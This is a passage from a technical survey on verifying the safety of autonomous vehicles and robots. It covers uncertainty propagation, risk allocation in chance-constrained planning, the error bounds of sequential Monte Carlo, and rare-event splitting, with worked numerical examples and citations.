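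Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*, bound the error without widening the margin. They represent a machine's predicted state as a mixture of bell curves. At each step they divide the mixture into regions, replace each region by one point, move the points according to the dynamics and add the noise back. This gives a bound β on the Wasserstein distance from the true distribution. For a straight-line safety limit and noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, their result becomes

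error in the probability ≤ √(0.80 × β / σ)

If β is one centimetre and σ is half a metre, the error could be as large as 0.13. Reducing it to 0.0009 would require β to be about a millionth of σ. Using more points per step makes β smaller, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Prattis and colleagues used only three points per step in their simulations. The controller kept to its constraints in three of four tests but violated them more than expected in the fourth, a wheeled robot with two-peaked noise. They attribute the excess violations to the small number of points and to the scope of the theorem, which covers a plan fixed in advance and not a controller that keeps replanning. Total variation is the other natural measure of error, but according to *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025),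 earlier total-variation guarantees generally become uninformative even over short horizons.

Moment matching is another fast alternative to sampling. Randone, Bortolussi and colleagues (2023), in *Inference of Probabilistic Programs with Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixtures*, replace the distribution after each program statement with a mixture of bell curves that has the same moments, such as the mean and variance. Their method handles if-statements, which Probabilistic Safety Programs exclude. They prove that the answer converges asymptotically to the exact one as they match more moments, but their practical version matches only means and covariances. On one 100-step tracking problem, it found the exact answer in 0.19 seconds, while two other systems took about 5 and 9 seconds.

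Matching two moments can still give very inaccurate probabilities for rare events. Suppose a drone must stay within 3.5 metres of its planned position, and its errors in two directions are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre. The probability that it strays farther than 3.5 metres is 0.0022. The practical version would replace the squared distance with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, which gives 0.00000015. If the highest allowed probability were 0.001, the check would pass a plan that it should refuse.

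Theorems about variational inference itself are also becoming more precise, but they rely on specific models or assumptions. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) proves upper and lower limits on the accuracy of variational inference for two models, neither of which describes vehicle motion. *From Tail Universality to Bernstein-von Mises* (2025) bounds errors in the probability of extreme events for a more flexible variational family, under assumptions about how quickly the tails fall off.

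### Conditions that share a variable

Combining exact probabilities for the separate conditions can still give a wrong answer. All ten comparisons in the obstacle program use the same w, and Kapoor and colleagues do not explain how their Boolean graph accounts for this dependence. If the method computes a probability for each comparison and multiplies these probabilities as if the comparisons were independent, the result can be too high.

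Suppose a drone flies through a gap with a sideways error w, in metres, that follows a standard normal distribution. It clears the left side if w > −1 and the right side if w < 1. Each condition holds with probability 0.841, and multiplying the two gives 0.708. The drone actually clears both sides with probability 0.683. The product is too high because multiplying assumes that the two failures sometimes coincide, but the drone can't miss on both sides at once. If the required probability is 0.7, the check accepts a plan it should reject, even though the program contains no negation and both input probabilities are exact.

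When conditions tend to fail together, multiplying their probabilities gives a conservative estimate of the probability that they all hold. The conditions w > 0.5 and w > 1 hold together with probability 0.159, but the product is 0.049. For normally distributed quantities, Slepian's lemma guarantees that the product is conservative if the limits are all upper bounds or all lower bounds and no two quantities are negatively correlated. A computer can check for negative correlations in the obstacle program by calculating x[i]ᵀ Sigma x[j], the covariance of w · x[i] and w · x[j]. In the battery program, the draws at different steps are independent, so the product is exact.

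When every condition must hold, multiplying their probabilities can understate the risk only slightly at strict thresholds. If the probabilities are exact and their product gives a violation probability of v, the true violation probability is at most −ln(1 − v), however the conditions depend on each other. This bound is 0.0010005 for v = 0.001 and 0.69 for v = 0.5, the limit in the air-race planner.

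Assuming independence is more dangerous when a safety constraint contains an "or". Suppose a plan is safe if either of two backup systems works, and each fails with probability 0.03. Assuming independence gives a violation probability of 0.0009, which is below a threshold of 0.001. But if every failure comes from a fault that disables both systems, the true probability is 0.03.

Some formulas give a lower bound under any dependence. Here a and b are the probabilities of two conditions, or lower bounds on them:

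| Safe if | Assuming independence | Under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | a × b | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative |
| Either holds | a + b − a × b | The larger of a and b |

The formula for "both" is the union bound, restated for the probability of safety. For the gap, it gives the exact answer, 0.683, because the two conditions never fail together. For the conditions w > 0.5 and w > 1, the failure probabilities add up to more than 1, so the formula gives a useless bound of 0. Small errors in the inputs also add up. If the lower bound for each of 300 conditions is 0.0001 too low, the bound on the violation probability rises by 0.03, which is thirty times a threshold of 0.001.

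### Splitting a risk budget

The union bound can greatly overestimate the probability of a collision. In *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, Frey, Steiner and How (2020) compared the bound, which sums collision probabilities over time steps, with 1,000 simulated driving runs for each planned trajectory. On 100 trajectories with an average collision probability of 0.26, the sum was too high by 2.98 on average, which put it above 3 even though a probability cannot exceed 1. On 50 safer trajectories, the true average was 0.03 and the sum was too high by 0.48. The sum is too high because it counts a car that stays inside an obstacle for ten steps ten times, and shorter time steps increase this overcounting.

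Frey and colleagues instead count only the probability that enters an obstacle during each interval. This cut the average excess to 0.09 on the first set and 0.006 on the second, and the calculation took 0.3 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for the simulations. The plain sum was never too low, but this estimate was more than 5% below the simulated value in 8% of the trials on the first set and 14% on the second, so it is not a sound bound.

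Chance-constrained planners, which require the machine to stay safe with at least a given probability, often divide a plan's total risk limit among its conditions. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, give the resulting margin for a straight-line limit and Gaussian uncertainty. With a share γ of the risk, the planned position must keep this distance from the limit:

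margin = Φ⁻¹(1 − γ) × standard deviation

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, a total risk budget of 0.01 and a position error with a standard deviation of half a metre. An equal split gives each step 0.0002 and requires a margin of 1.77 metres at every step. If one step passes through a narrow gap, the planner can give that step half of the budget and split the rest equally among the other 49. The margin at the gap shrinks to 1.29 metres, and the margin at the other steps grows only to 1.86 metres. The total risk limit is the same, but the robot may now fit through the gap.

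An equal split is still common because it takes little computation. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) uses one despite the extra caution, because it needs fewer variables and keeps the optimisation problem convex, and so easier to solve. Barbosa and Löfberg instead optimise the split during planning. Choosing the split and the robot's reactions to disturbances together is hard, so they prepare a set of possible reactions in advance, and the solver selects from these.

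If the error may not be Gaussian, a planner can use a margin that works for every distribution with the given mean and variance. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) takes this approach, with an equal split. For small shares, this margin is much larger than the Gaussian one. At γ = 0.0002, a single straight-line limit needs about 71 standard deviations instead of 3.5.

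*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which robots collided much less often than their risk bounds allowed, and it links this excessive caution to robots that freeze because no movement seems safe enough. It also describes the opposite problem, probability dilution, in which a plan passes because the robot knows too little about an obstacle's position. If the probability is spread over a kilometre, the calculated chance that the obstacle is on the robot's path is tiny.

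When all the steps depend on one hidden quantity, a planner can avoid splitting its risk budget across them. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, consider a robot arm that must push an object into a slot whose exact position is unknown. For each possible position, they simulate the whole plan and keep only the smallest safety margin across its steps. The plan violates the constraint exactly when this minimum is negative, so the probability of a negative minimum covers every step and accounts for the dependence between steps.

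Enwerem and colleagues use a constraint that limits the average over the worst outcomes. If the smallest margin, averaged over the worst 5% of cases, is not negative, the plan is safe with probability at least 0.95. In simulation, their most cautious setting succeeded in 82% of attempts without a contact violation, compared with 50% for a chance-constrained controller that relied on a single estimate of the position. The 0.95 bound is proved for exact averages, but the simulated controller estimates them from a finite set of weighted samples and replaces the strict constraint with a penalty, so they state that it does not guarantee the constraint.

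## Sequential Monte Carlo and its error with finitely many particles

Much of the trouble with Probabilistic Safety Programs came from the formulas that combine separate probabilities, which sampling does not need. Each sample is a complete possible world, so conditions that share a variable also share its value, and curved motion or unusual noise takes no extra work. But hardly any samples agree with a long series of observations, so sequential Monte Carlo processes the observations one at a time. After each one, it copies samples that agree well with the data and drops many of the others. The samples are called particles.

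### Propose, weight, resample, move

With 1,000 particles, the crossing check with two silent readings starts like this:

1. Propose: each particle runs the program as far as the next observation, drawing random values on the way. About 100 particles now contain a pedestrian.
2. Weight: each particle gets a weight equal to the probability of the observed value in its world. For a silent reading, that is 0.05 with a pedestrian and 0.98 without.
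3. Resample: the algorithm draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. On average, 5.6 of them contain a pedestrian.
4. Move: the algorithm makes small random changes to each particle, usually with a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo. A move might propose adding or removing a pedestrian, and accept the change or not depending on how probable the new world is.

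The cycle repeats at the second silent reading, and the pedestrians' share of the total weight falls to 0.00029. Each particle then runs to the end of the program, and the share of particles with a hit estimates the violation probability. The average weights at the two stages are about 0.887 and 0.975, and their product, 0.865, estimates the probability of both observations together.

Moves are included because resampling leaves many particles identical, as Marion and colleagues explain. Particle filters, the form of sequential Monte Carlo used for tracking, often omit this step because it takes a lot of computation. To accept or reject a change, the computer must calculate how it affects the probability of the whole run. In *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026) compile a program into one that recomputes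 only the affected parts. In a clustering program, assigning one data point to a different cluster then takes the same time regardless of the number of other points. They also found that a bug made Gen, an established system with similar shortcuts, return a wrong answer on a simple model without warning, a kind of error that no theorem about particle numbers covers.

### Pausing a program at every observation

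A language that runs this algorithm on arbitrary programs has to stop every copy at an observation, compare the copies and let the chosen ones continue. In a simple method described by Van de Meent and colleagues, the system stops each run at the next `observe` by raising a special error, and saves the values drawn so far. After resampling, it restarts the program from the beginning, reusing the saved values until it reaches new code. With 100 observations, this executes 5,050 segments of the program instead of 100.

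*A Compilation Target for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014) avoids the repetition by duplicating the running program. All copies wait at a barrier after each observation. The system then ends the copies that resampling dropped and forks those it chose more than once. WebPPL and Anglican, two languages with sequential Monte Carlo built in, store the rest of each run as a function to call later.

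Copies do not always reach the same observation. If a car uses its radar only in fog, the foggy copies stop at the radar reading while the others go on to the next camera image. Resampling then compares copies weighted by different evidence. Lundén, Çaylak and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Alignment in Higher-Order Probabilistic Programming Languages*, show the harm with a small program that takes one of two branches with equal probability. One branch multiplies the weight by 1 and then by 10, and the other by 10 and then by 1, so the branches end up equally probable. But with 1,000 particles, resampling after the first weight leaves only about 91 in the first branch. The second resampling restores the balance, but about 500 particles are now duplicates of those 91.

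Their remedy, aligned resampling, uses an analysis to find the observations that every run reaches in the same order, and resamples only there. The analysis takes 5 to 30 milliseconds. On a model of bird evolution whose log evidence was known to be −304.75, aligned resampling gave precise estimates with 10,000 particles. Resampling at every observation had not converged with a million particles, and took about twice as long. Alignment also made the estimates for an aircraft-tracking program much more precise, although the difference in speed was smaller.

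Alignment affects efficiency, but the estimates converge with or without it. Lundén, Borgström and Broman (2020) prove in *Correctness of Sequential Monte Carlo Inference for Probabilistic Programming Languages* that any placement of the resampling points is valid under mild conditions, for example if the number of resamplings has an upper limit. Anglican stops with an error if some copies have finished and others have not, which is stricter than this result requires. "Correct" here means only that the estimates approach the posterior as the number of particles grows, and that the estimate of the evidence is unbiased (right on average).

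A safety check needs a lower bound on B, the weight of the worlds that fit the observations and satisfy the constraint, and an upper bound on A, the weight of the violating worlds. If the programmer adds `observe(safe)` at the end of the program, the evidence becomes B. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative unbiased estimate exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower bound on B with 95% confidence, however few particles there are. Unbiasedness does not give an upper bound on A, because an estimate can be zero most of the time and still be correct on average if it is occasionally much too high.

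### Proposals that use the data

The simplest version, the bootstrap particle filter, uses the program's own random draws as proposals, without taking the next observation into account. Perov, Le and Wood (2015) note in *Data-driven Sequential Monte Carlo in Probabilistic Programming* that such proposals are usually far from the best, and show an example in which proposals based on the data need considerably fewer particles.

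The example of the robot on the pavement shows how quickly particles go to waste. The robot draws the pedestrian's distance from a bell curve centred on 6 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, then observes a reading of 4.75 metres. The effective sample size, a common measure of the waste, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the original rangefinder, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, 1,000 particles have an effective size of about 344. With a rangefinder ten times as precise, the bootstrap filter does worse, with an effective size of only about 32, because few of the proposed distances lie close enough to the reading.

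A custom proposal would draw the distance from near the reading instead. To keep the answer correct, the weight becomes

weight = prior density × likelihood / proposal density

Lundén, Borgström and Broman's theorem requires that the proposal can produce every world with positive posterior probability. If a proposal learned from data never generates a pedestrian behind a van, the filter will estimate zero risk from one, however many particles it uses. If the proposal does generate such pedestrians, but much too rarely, it meets the theorem's requirement, but the few particles that contain one get enormous weights. The estimate is then usually too low and occasionally far too high.

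Calculating the right weight by hand is difficult when the proposal is a complicated procedure, such as a detector followed by a random correction. *SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos and colleagues, 2023) lets the programmer write proposals as probabilistic programs, and its implementation in Gen calculates the weights automatically. In tests that included tracking objects in three dimensions, such proposals could improve the results while reducing computation.

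### Parallel execution and unbounded loops

Modern processors are fastest when they apply one operation to a whole array of numbers. Particles can be processed this way, but the usual methods of pausing and resuming programs are poorly suited to it. Boreale and Collodi (2025), in *Parallelizable Feynman-Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming*, turn a program into a graph in which all particles move together, one transition at a time. Resampling follows every transition, so the particles are always aligned.

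The extended version of Boreale and Collodi's paper (2026) reports that their system took 2.3 seconds to run a million particles on an aircraft-tracking program with six radars, while the compiled language CorePPL took 26.5 seconds. With 100,000 particles, their system took 0.35 seconds on this program, and the two were about equally fast across the full set of programs. CorePPL was faster on programs with few observations because it resamples only at observations.

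The speed comparison also suggests that a stable estimate can be inaccurate. One program tosses two coins until both show tails. CorePPL's estimate for it stayed at about 2.77 between 100,000 and a million particles, while rejection sampling and Boreale and Collodi's system both gave 3.41.

Their paper also deals with loops that have no fixed limit. Suppose the filter stops after t steps. Let q be the weighted share of particles that have finished by then, and r the weighted share that have finished with a violation. For a violation probability p, their theorem gives

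r ≤ p ≤ r/q + (1/q − 1)

If r is 0.0002 and q is 0.9995, p is at most 0.0007, and a check with a threshold of 0.001 can allow the action. If q is only 0.999, the upper limit rises to 0.0012 and the check is inconclusive. The two limits converge as the number of steps increases, provided the program finishes with probability 1.

These limits are sound only if r and q are exact, but a filter only estimates them. In a random-walk example, Boreale and Collodi estimated the limits on an average after 60 steps. Plain weighted simulation gave 0.40 and 1.60, while the filter with 10,000 particles gave 0.77 and 0.85. Both methods were estimating the same two numbers, so at least one was far off.

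### How many particles are enough?

Most theory about sequential Monte Carlo describes what happens as the number of particles approaches infinity. Marion and colleagues prove a result for a finite number. It applies to S stages that lead from an initial distribution, from which the algorithm can draw exactly, to the target distribution. There are two assumptions:

- No weight exceeds W, and no normalising ratio exceeds Z. When each stage adds one observation, the normalising ratio is 1 divided by the probability of that observation given the earlier ones.
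- The moves at each stage mix well enough. More exactly, suppose the particles start from a distribution that gives no event more than twice its correct probability. The t moves must then bring the distribution to within 1/(8NS) of the correct one in total variation.

If the number of particles N satisfies

N ≥ ½ · ln(128S) · max(9W²Z², 1/ε²)

the estimated probability of any event is within ε of the true value with probability at least 3/4.

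For ten stages, half the logarithm is 3.58. If WZ is 10, the first term in the maximum is 900. An error of ε = 0.01 makes the second term 10,000, so about 36,000 particles are enough. For ε = 0.0001, the theorem gives about 358 million. The weights affect N only when the required accuracy is low, which in this example means ε above 1/30.

A confidence of 3/4 is too low for a safety decision, but repeating the procedure and taking the median raises it quickly. The median can be off by more than ε only if more than half the runs are off by more than ε. With nine independent runs, the probability of this is below 0.05, so 95% confidence at ε = 0.01 requires about 320,000 particles in all. With 111 runs, the probability that the median is off by more than ε is at most one in a million.

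Without observations, plain simulation needs only about 18,000 runs to reach the theorem's accuracy and confidence. With ten observations that each have probability 1/10 given the earlier ones, only one run in ten billion agrees with all of them, so rejection sampling would need more than 10^14 runs. Marion and colleagues make a similar comparison with importance sampling, which weights each run once at the end. The computation it requires grows with the square of Γ, the largest ratio of the target density to the initial density, while sequential Monte Carlo's grows roughly with the logarithm of Γ, multiplied by the computation for the moves.

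Engineers can sometimes check the first assumption in advance. At the crossing, every detector reading has a probability between 0.02 and 0.98 whether or not a pedestrian is there, so W is at most 0.98 and Z at most 50. For a sensor whose readings can be arbitrarily improbable, Z has no such limit. Engineers can then estimate Z from the average weights, but the estimate is reliable only if there are already enough particles.

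The second assumption is much harder to check. One way to state it uses the spectral gap ρ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how fast the moves make a particle's position independent of its starting point. The theorem then requires ln(16NS)/ρ moves per particle and stage. For 36,000 particles and ten stages, that is about 156 moves if ρ is 0.1 and about 15,600 if ρ is 0.001. For most realistic programs, nobody knows ρ. Watching the particles does not reveal it reliably, because particles stuck in one part of the distribution can look the same as particles that have explored all of it.

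The theorem also assumes a fixed state space, so the particles must describe the same unknown quantities at every stage. It covers a stationary pedestrian who is either present or absent, but not a program that draws a new position at every time step.

### Tracking over time

A particle filter that follows a moving pedestrian makes a new sampling error at every step and also carries over the errors from earlier steps. The total error stays bounded only if the old errors fade. *Long-term stability of sequential Monte Carlo methods under verifiable conditions* (2012) outlines the classical argument. Suppose each step adds an error of at most c/√N and shrinks every earlier error by a factor ρ below 1. (This ρ is a forgetting rate, unrelated to the spectral gap.) The total error after any number of steps is then at most

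c/√N × (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = c / (√N × (1 − ρ))

If ρ is 0.9, the total error is at most ten times the error of a single step. If ρ is 0.99, the total can be a hundred times the single-step error, and the filter may need 10,000 times as many particles as a single step would for the same accuracy.

*On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023) proves a bound of the same form for the conditional particle filter, a variant in which one particle follows a given path. The error is at most an explicit constant divided by √N at every time step. Such a bound limits the typical size of the error, and converting it into an (ε, δ) guarantee gives a larger error bound. If the root-mean-square error is 0.001, Chebyshev's inequality allows an error of up to 0.0045 at 95% confidence, which is too large for a threshold of 0.001.

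Such results usually require uniform mixing, which means that the system must be able to reach the same next states from every current state, with probabilities that differ by no more than a fixed factor. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) calls this condition "unrealistically strong". Ordinary traffic violates it, because a car at one end of a street cannot be at the other end a tenth of a second later. Constant unknowns, such as whether a detector is faulty, are a more serious problem because their values never change, so errors about them need not fade.

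*Stability of Feynman-Kac formulae with path-dependent potentials* (2009) bounds the error uniformly over time under weaker assumptions. It covers models in which the weights depend on earlier states as well as the current one, but its bound shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. The paper adds that no such bound is available for many practical models. For a vehicle, there is therefore often good reason to expect a particle filter to stay accurate, but seldom a numerical error bound to use in the safety check.

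### Several separate possibilities

Safety problems often have a posterior with separate clusters of probability, called modes. The pedestrian may be on the left or right of a van, and no small move leads from one mode to the other. Marion and colleagues' theorem is of little use here because it requires moves that mix across the whole space.

Mathews and Schmidler (2022), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions*, require mixing only within each mode, so resampling has to keep the right number of particles in each one. They show that sequential Monte Carlo can run in polynomial time on some problems where the corresponding Markov chain is exponentially slow, but the number of particles needed grows by a factor of 1/μ², where μ is the smallest probability of any mode at any stage.

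Rare but dangerous modes make this factor huge. At the crossing, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" are two modes, and after two silent readings μ is 0.00029. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most 0.01 with probability 3/4 if we use about 3 × 10^16 particles, which is probably far more than necessary. About 350,000 independent draws from the posterior would typically give the pedestrian's probability to within 10%. But no one has proved that sequential Monte Carlo does as well in general, and even 350,000 particles are more than many vehicles can run.

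### When no particle contains the pedestrian

Suppose the car has 1,000 independent particles after the two silent readings. The probability that none of them contains a pedestrian is (1 − 0.00029)^1000, or about 0.75, and in that case the filter estimates the violation probability as exactly zero. The estimate is also zero if some particles contain a pedestrian but no pedestrian is hit in the random draws. In total, the filter returns zero about 92% of the time, although the true violation probability is 0.000087.

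This is compatible with Marion and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees an error of at most about 0.05 with two stages and 1,000 particles. Zero is well within 0.05 of the truth. Taking the median of nine runs makes the problem worse, because the median is zero more than 99.9% of the time. The mean of the nine runs would still be right on average.

The decision is correct here anyway, because the true risk is below the threshold of 0.001. If the violation probability were 0.002, twice the threshold, 1,000 independent particles would contain no violation 13.5% of the time. In those cases, a check that treats the estimate as exact would pass the action.

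The loss can also affect later estimates. If the detector reports a pedestrian three times in a row after the two silent readings, each report multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, and the posterior probability rises to about 97%. A filter without moves that has lost its last world with a pedestrian still gives a probability of zero, because resampling can only copy worlds it already has.

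Moves that add and remove pedestrians make the loss temporary but do not prevent it. Even when the moves work perfectly, the particles are almost independent draws from the posterior, and 75% of the time none of 1,000 such draws contains a pedestrian.

The effective sample size does not reveal any of this. Once every particle is in an empty crossing, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, its maximum. A confidence interval is more informative. For 1,000 independent particles without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation probability is about 0.003. This is above a threshold of 0.001, so the check should remain undecided and the car should brake. However, resampled particles are not independent, because many descend from the same ancestor, so the ordinary interval can be too narrow.

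### Keeping the dangerous worlds

The easiest improvement is to calculate the risk before the last resampling. After the first silent reading, about five or six of the 1,000 particles contain a pedestrian. The second reading gives these particles small weights but does not remove them. If the filter estimates the risk from the weights and draws each hit at random, the estimate is zero about 18% of the time, compared with 92% after resampling. If it instead multiplies the share of the weight on particles with a pedestrian by 0.3, the known probability of a hit, the estimate is zero only when no such particles are left, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Further silent readings would still remove these particles if the filter resampled after each one.

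A proposal that favours danger generates more particles with a pedestrian. If the filter draws a pedestrian with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, it corrects for this by multiplying the weights of particles with a pedestrian by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the weights of the others by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Without resampling, about 500 particles still contain a pedestrian after two readings without a detection. If the filter again uses the known probability of a hit, the estimated risk has a typical error of about 6%, compared with about 186% for 1,000 independent draws from the posterior.

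Ordinary resampling would undo this at once, because it selects particles by weight and the first silent reading would again leave only five or six with a pedestrian. The selection also has to favour dangerous particles. For example, the filter can multiply the chance of selecting each particle with a pedestrian by 100, then divide the weight of each one selected by 100. The estimates remain consistent, and more of the dangerous particles survive. Splitting, a method for simulating rare violations, similarly makes extra copies of runs that are approaching a violation.

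Stratification reserves a fixed number of particles for each case. The car could run one filter with 500 particles that all contain a pedestrian and another with 500 that contain none. Resampling takes place only within each group. Each filter estimates the probability of the observations in its own case, and multiplying by the prior gives the weight of that case:

| Case | Prior | Probability of two silent readings | Weight |
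|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| No pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.9604 | 0.86436 |

In this small example, the weights have no sampling error and equal those calculated by hand earlier. In a larger program, the filters would still sample positions and speeds, but they could not lose the pedestrian case. Stratification does not protect against a danger that nobody listed, because the programmer has to know which cases to separate.

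When the rare branch is a yes-or-no choice, each particle can store the probability of a pedestrian instead of a sampled answer. Bayes' rule updates that probability after each reading, while sampling handles the continuous quantities. The probability becomes small but never reaches zero, and three pedestrian reports in a row bring it back to 97%. The method is limited by the number of combinations, since ten places that may each hide a pedestrian give 1,024. Ten separate probabilities are enough, however, if the places are independent and each reading concerns only one place.

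## Estimating rare violations in simulation

Before a car or drone goes into service, engineers can test it in simulation for days because the computation has no real-time deadline. Here the probabilistic program is a simulator with the controller running inside it, and the random draws are sensor errors, traffic and weather. There are usually no observations to condition on, so the violation probability p is the chance that a simulated run breaks the constraint.

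A well-designed system very rarely violates its safety constraint, so estimating p, the probability that a run violates it, can take many simulations. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, gives the usual rule that plain simulation needs about 100/p runs for a standard error of 10% of p, or a million runs if p is 0.0001. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, note that p can be as low as one in a billion for safety-critical systems, which would take 100 billion runs.

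### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. Suppose a car hits the vehicle in front in one run out of 10,000. Perhaps one run in ten brings the gap below 8 metres, one in ten of those brings it below 4 metres, one in ten of those below 1.5 metres, and one in ten of those to zero. The violation probability is the product of the four pass rates:

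p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The algorithm estimates each rate separately. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, applies it to failures of wireless networks, with fixed levels and M runs per level. For the car, it works like this:

1. Start M runs and continue each one until the gap falls below 8 metres or the run ends.
2. Save the complete state of the simulator at the moment a run reaches the level.
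3. Draw M of the saved states at random, with replacement, and continue each with fresh random numbers until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat up to the last level, which is the collision, and multiply the pass rates.

This is a form of sequential Monte Carlo in which closeness to a violation, and not agreement with sensor data, decides which particles to copy. If the levels behave independently, the relative variance of the estimate (its variance divided by p²) is approximately the sum of

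(1 − pₖ) / (pₖ × M)

over the levels, where pₖ is the pass rate at level k. Each rate of 0.1 contributes 9/M, so four levels give 36/M. A standard error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, which requires M = 3,600. That makes 14,400 runs in total, most of them partial, compared with about a million plain runs. For p = 10^-8, eight levels need 7,200 runs each, or 57,600 in total, compared with ten billion.

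These figures assume that the simulator can restart from a saved state, including the controller's memory, and continue with new randomness. If it reuses the old random numbers, all copies of a state have the same future, and 3,600 runs contain only about 360 different ones. The formula also ignores the history that copies share, which can make the true error larger. For simulators that cannot restart midway, a related method called subset simulation makes small random changes to the inputs of complete runs. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, said they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables limit these techniques.

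The levels also have to be well placed, and Walter notes that the variance is smallest when all pass rates are equal. If the first three rates were 0.5 and the last 0.0008, their product would still be 0.0001, but each level would need about 125,000 runs for a 10% error. Adaptive multilevel splitting avoids guessing the levels by discarding a fixed number of the safest runs at each stage and replacing them with copies of the others. In the ideal case, with one run replaced at a time in a population of N, Walter gives a relative variance of p^(−1/N) − 1. For p = 0.0001, a population of 926 reaches a 10% error after about 8,500 replacements.

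Adaptive splitting can give wrong estimates if it mishandles runs that are equally close to a violation. Such ties happen easily when the closeness measure includes a yes-or-no condition such as "in the same lane". *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) tests a faulty version that always replaces exactly one run, even when several are tied as the farthest from a violation. This version estimated 0.00017 when the true probability was 0.00036, and in a rarer case its estimate was almost 100 times too low. Walter derives corrected estimators for ties.

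### When the closeness measure hides a failure

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* proves that a correct implementation of adaptive multilevel splitting is unbiased for any measure of closeness to a violation. However, its estimate can still be too low in nearly every run.

Suppose that collisions have a probability of 0.0001, and that half come from late braking, which shrinks the gap gradually. The other half come from a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van early in the run, with no warning in the measured gap. With 3,600 runs at the first level, there is an 84% chance that none of them contains a pedestrian collision. Later levels cannot add one, because they continue from states in which the car has already passed the van. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value, and most repeated attempts give similar results. Occasionally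 a pedestrian steps out, and that one run passes every level at once and raises the estimate by about 0.00028. The average over many attempts is correct, but with a risk threshold of 0.00008, most attempts would lead to the approval of a system that should fail.

The 2015 paper measured this effect on a standard physics problem. A randomly moving particle has a probability of about 1.7 in a billion of travelling from one valley to another, through either an upper or a lower channel. The experiment repeated the algorithm two million times, with 100 copies of the particle each time. When closeness meant distance from the starting point, about half of the successful repetitions used each channel. When it meant horizontal position, 98% used only the lower channel, and their average estimate was about a third of the true value. Fewer than one in 1,000 used only the upper channel, and those gave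 estimates more than 1,000 times too high. An engineer who repeated the algorithm a few hundred times would probably get consistent estimates that were all below the true value.

The paper recommends trying several closeness measures and adding repetitions until their confidence intervals overlap. This works only if the measures miss different kinds of failure. Ten variants of the distance to the nearest visible road user would all miss the pedestrian behind the van. A failure can also be rare because of its timing, such as when a sensor restarts just as the car ahead brakes. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) explains that measures that ignore timers are ineffective for such failures, and derives measures that include timers.

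### Splitting on traffic rules

A safety constraint written in Signal Temporal Logic has a margin that measures how far a run is from violating it. For an inequality such as "the gap exceeds one metre", the margin is the amount by which the inequality holds. For "and" it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "always" it is the smallest margin over time. A negative margin means a violation. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) uses this margin to guide adaptive splitting, and stores intermediate results so that each new time step updates the margin without re-evaluating the whole run.

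The test case is a car that has to change lanes around a stationary obstacle while two other vehicles merge nearby. Each simulation covers four seconds, and all the randomness comes from perception. A statistical model, trained on 65,500 entries from a public driving dataset, imitates the misses and position errors of a real lidar detector. The four constraints formalise rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Splitting started with 250 runs and discarded the 25 safest at each stage. The table gives the average estimates over five repetitions, with 100,000 plain runs as the reference.

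| Rule | Reference | Splitting | 250 plain runs | Learned importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 | 0.012 | 0.000007 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0 | 8 × 10^-22 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 0 | 4 × 10^-18 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0.00035 | 0 | 0 |

The splitting estimates were within about a third of the reference for the first three rules, but the estimate for the rarest rule was seven times the reference. That reference is uncertain because it rests on about five violations, but the splitting estimate is still about three times the upper end of a 95% interval for five violations in 100,000 runs (0.000016 to 0.00012). In the ideal case, a single repetition with these settings would have a standard error of about 20%. The reported spread was five times the estimate, which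 suggests that one repetition contributed nearly all of the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy also found that, for this rule, discarding too many or too few runs per stage often left all runs with the same margin, so the algorithm could not continue.

The comparison with 250 plain runs is uneven because splitting runs more simulations after its first 250. For a probability of 0.002, it would need about 59 stages in the ideal case, or some 1,700 full and partial runs. That many plain runs would contain three or four violations on average, so plain simulation would usually give an estimate above zero. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of simulations complicates the comparison.

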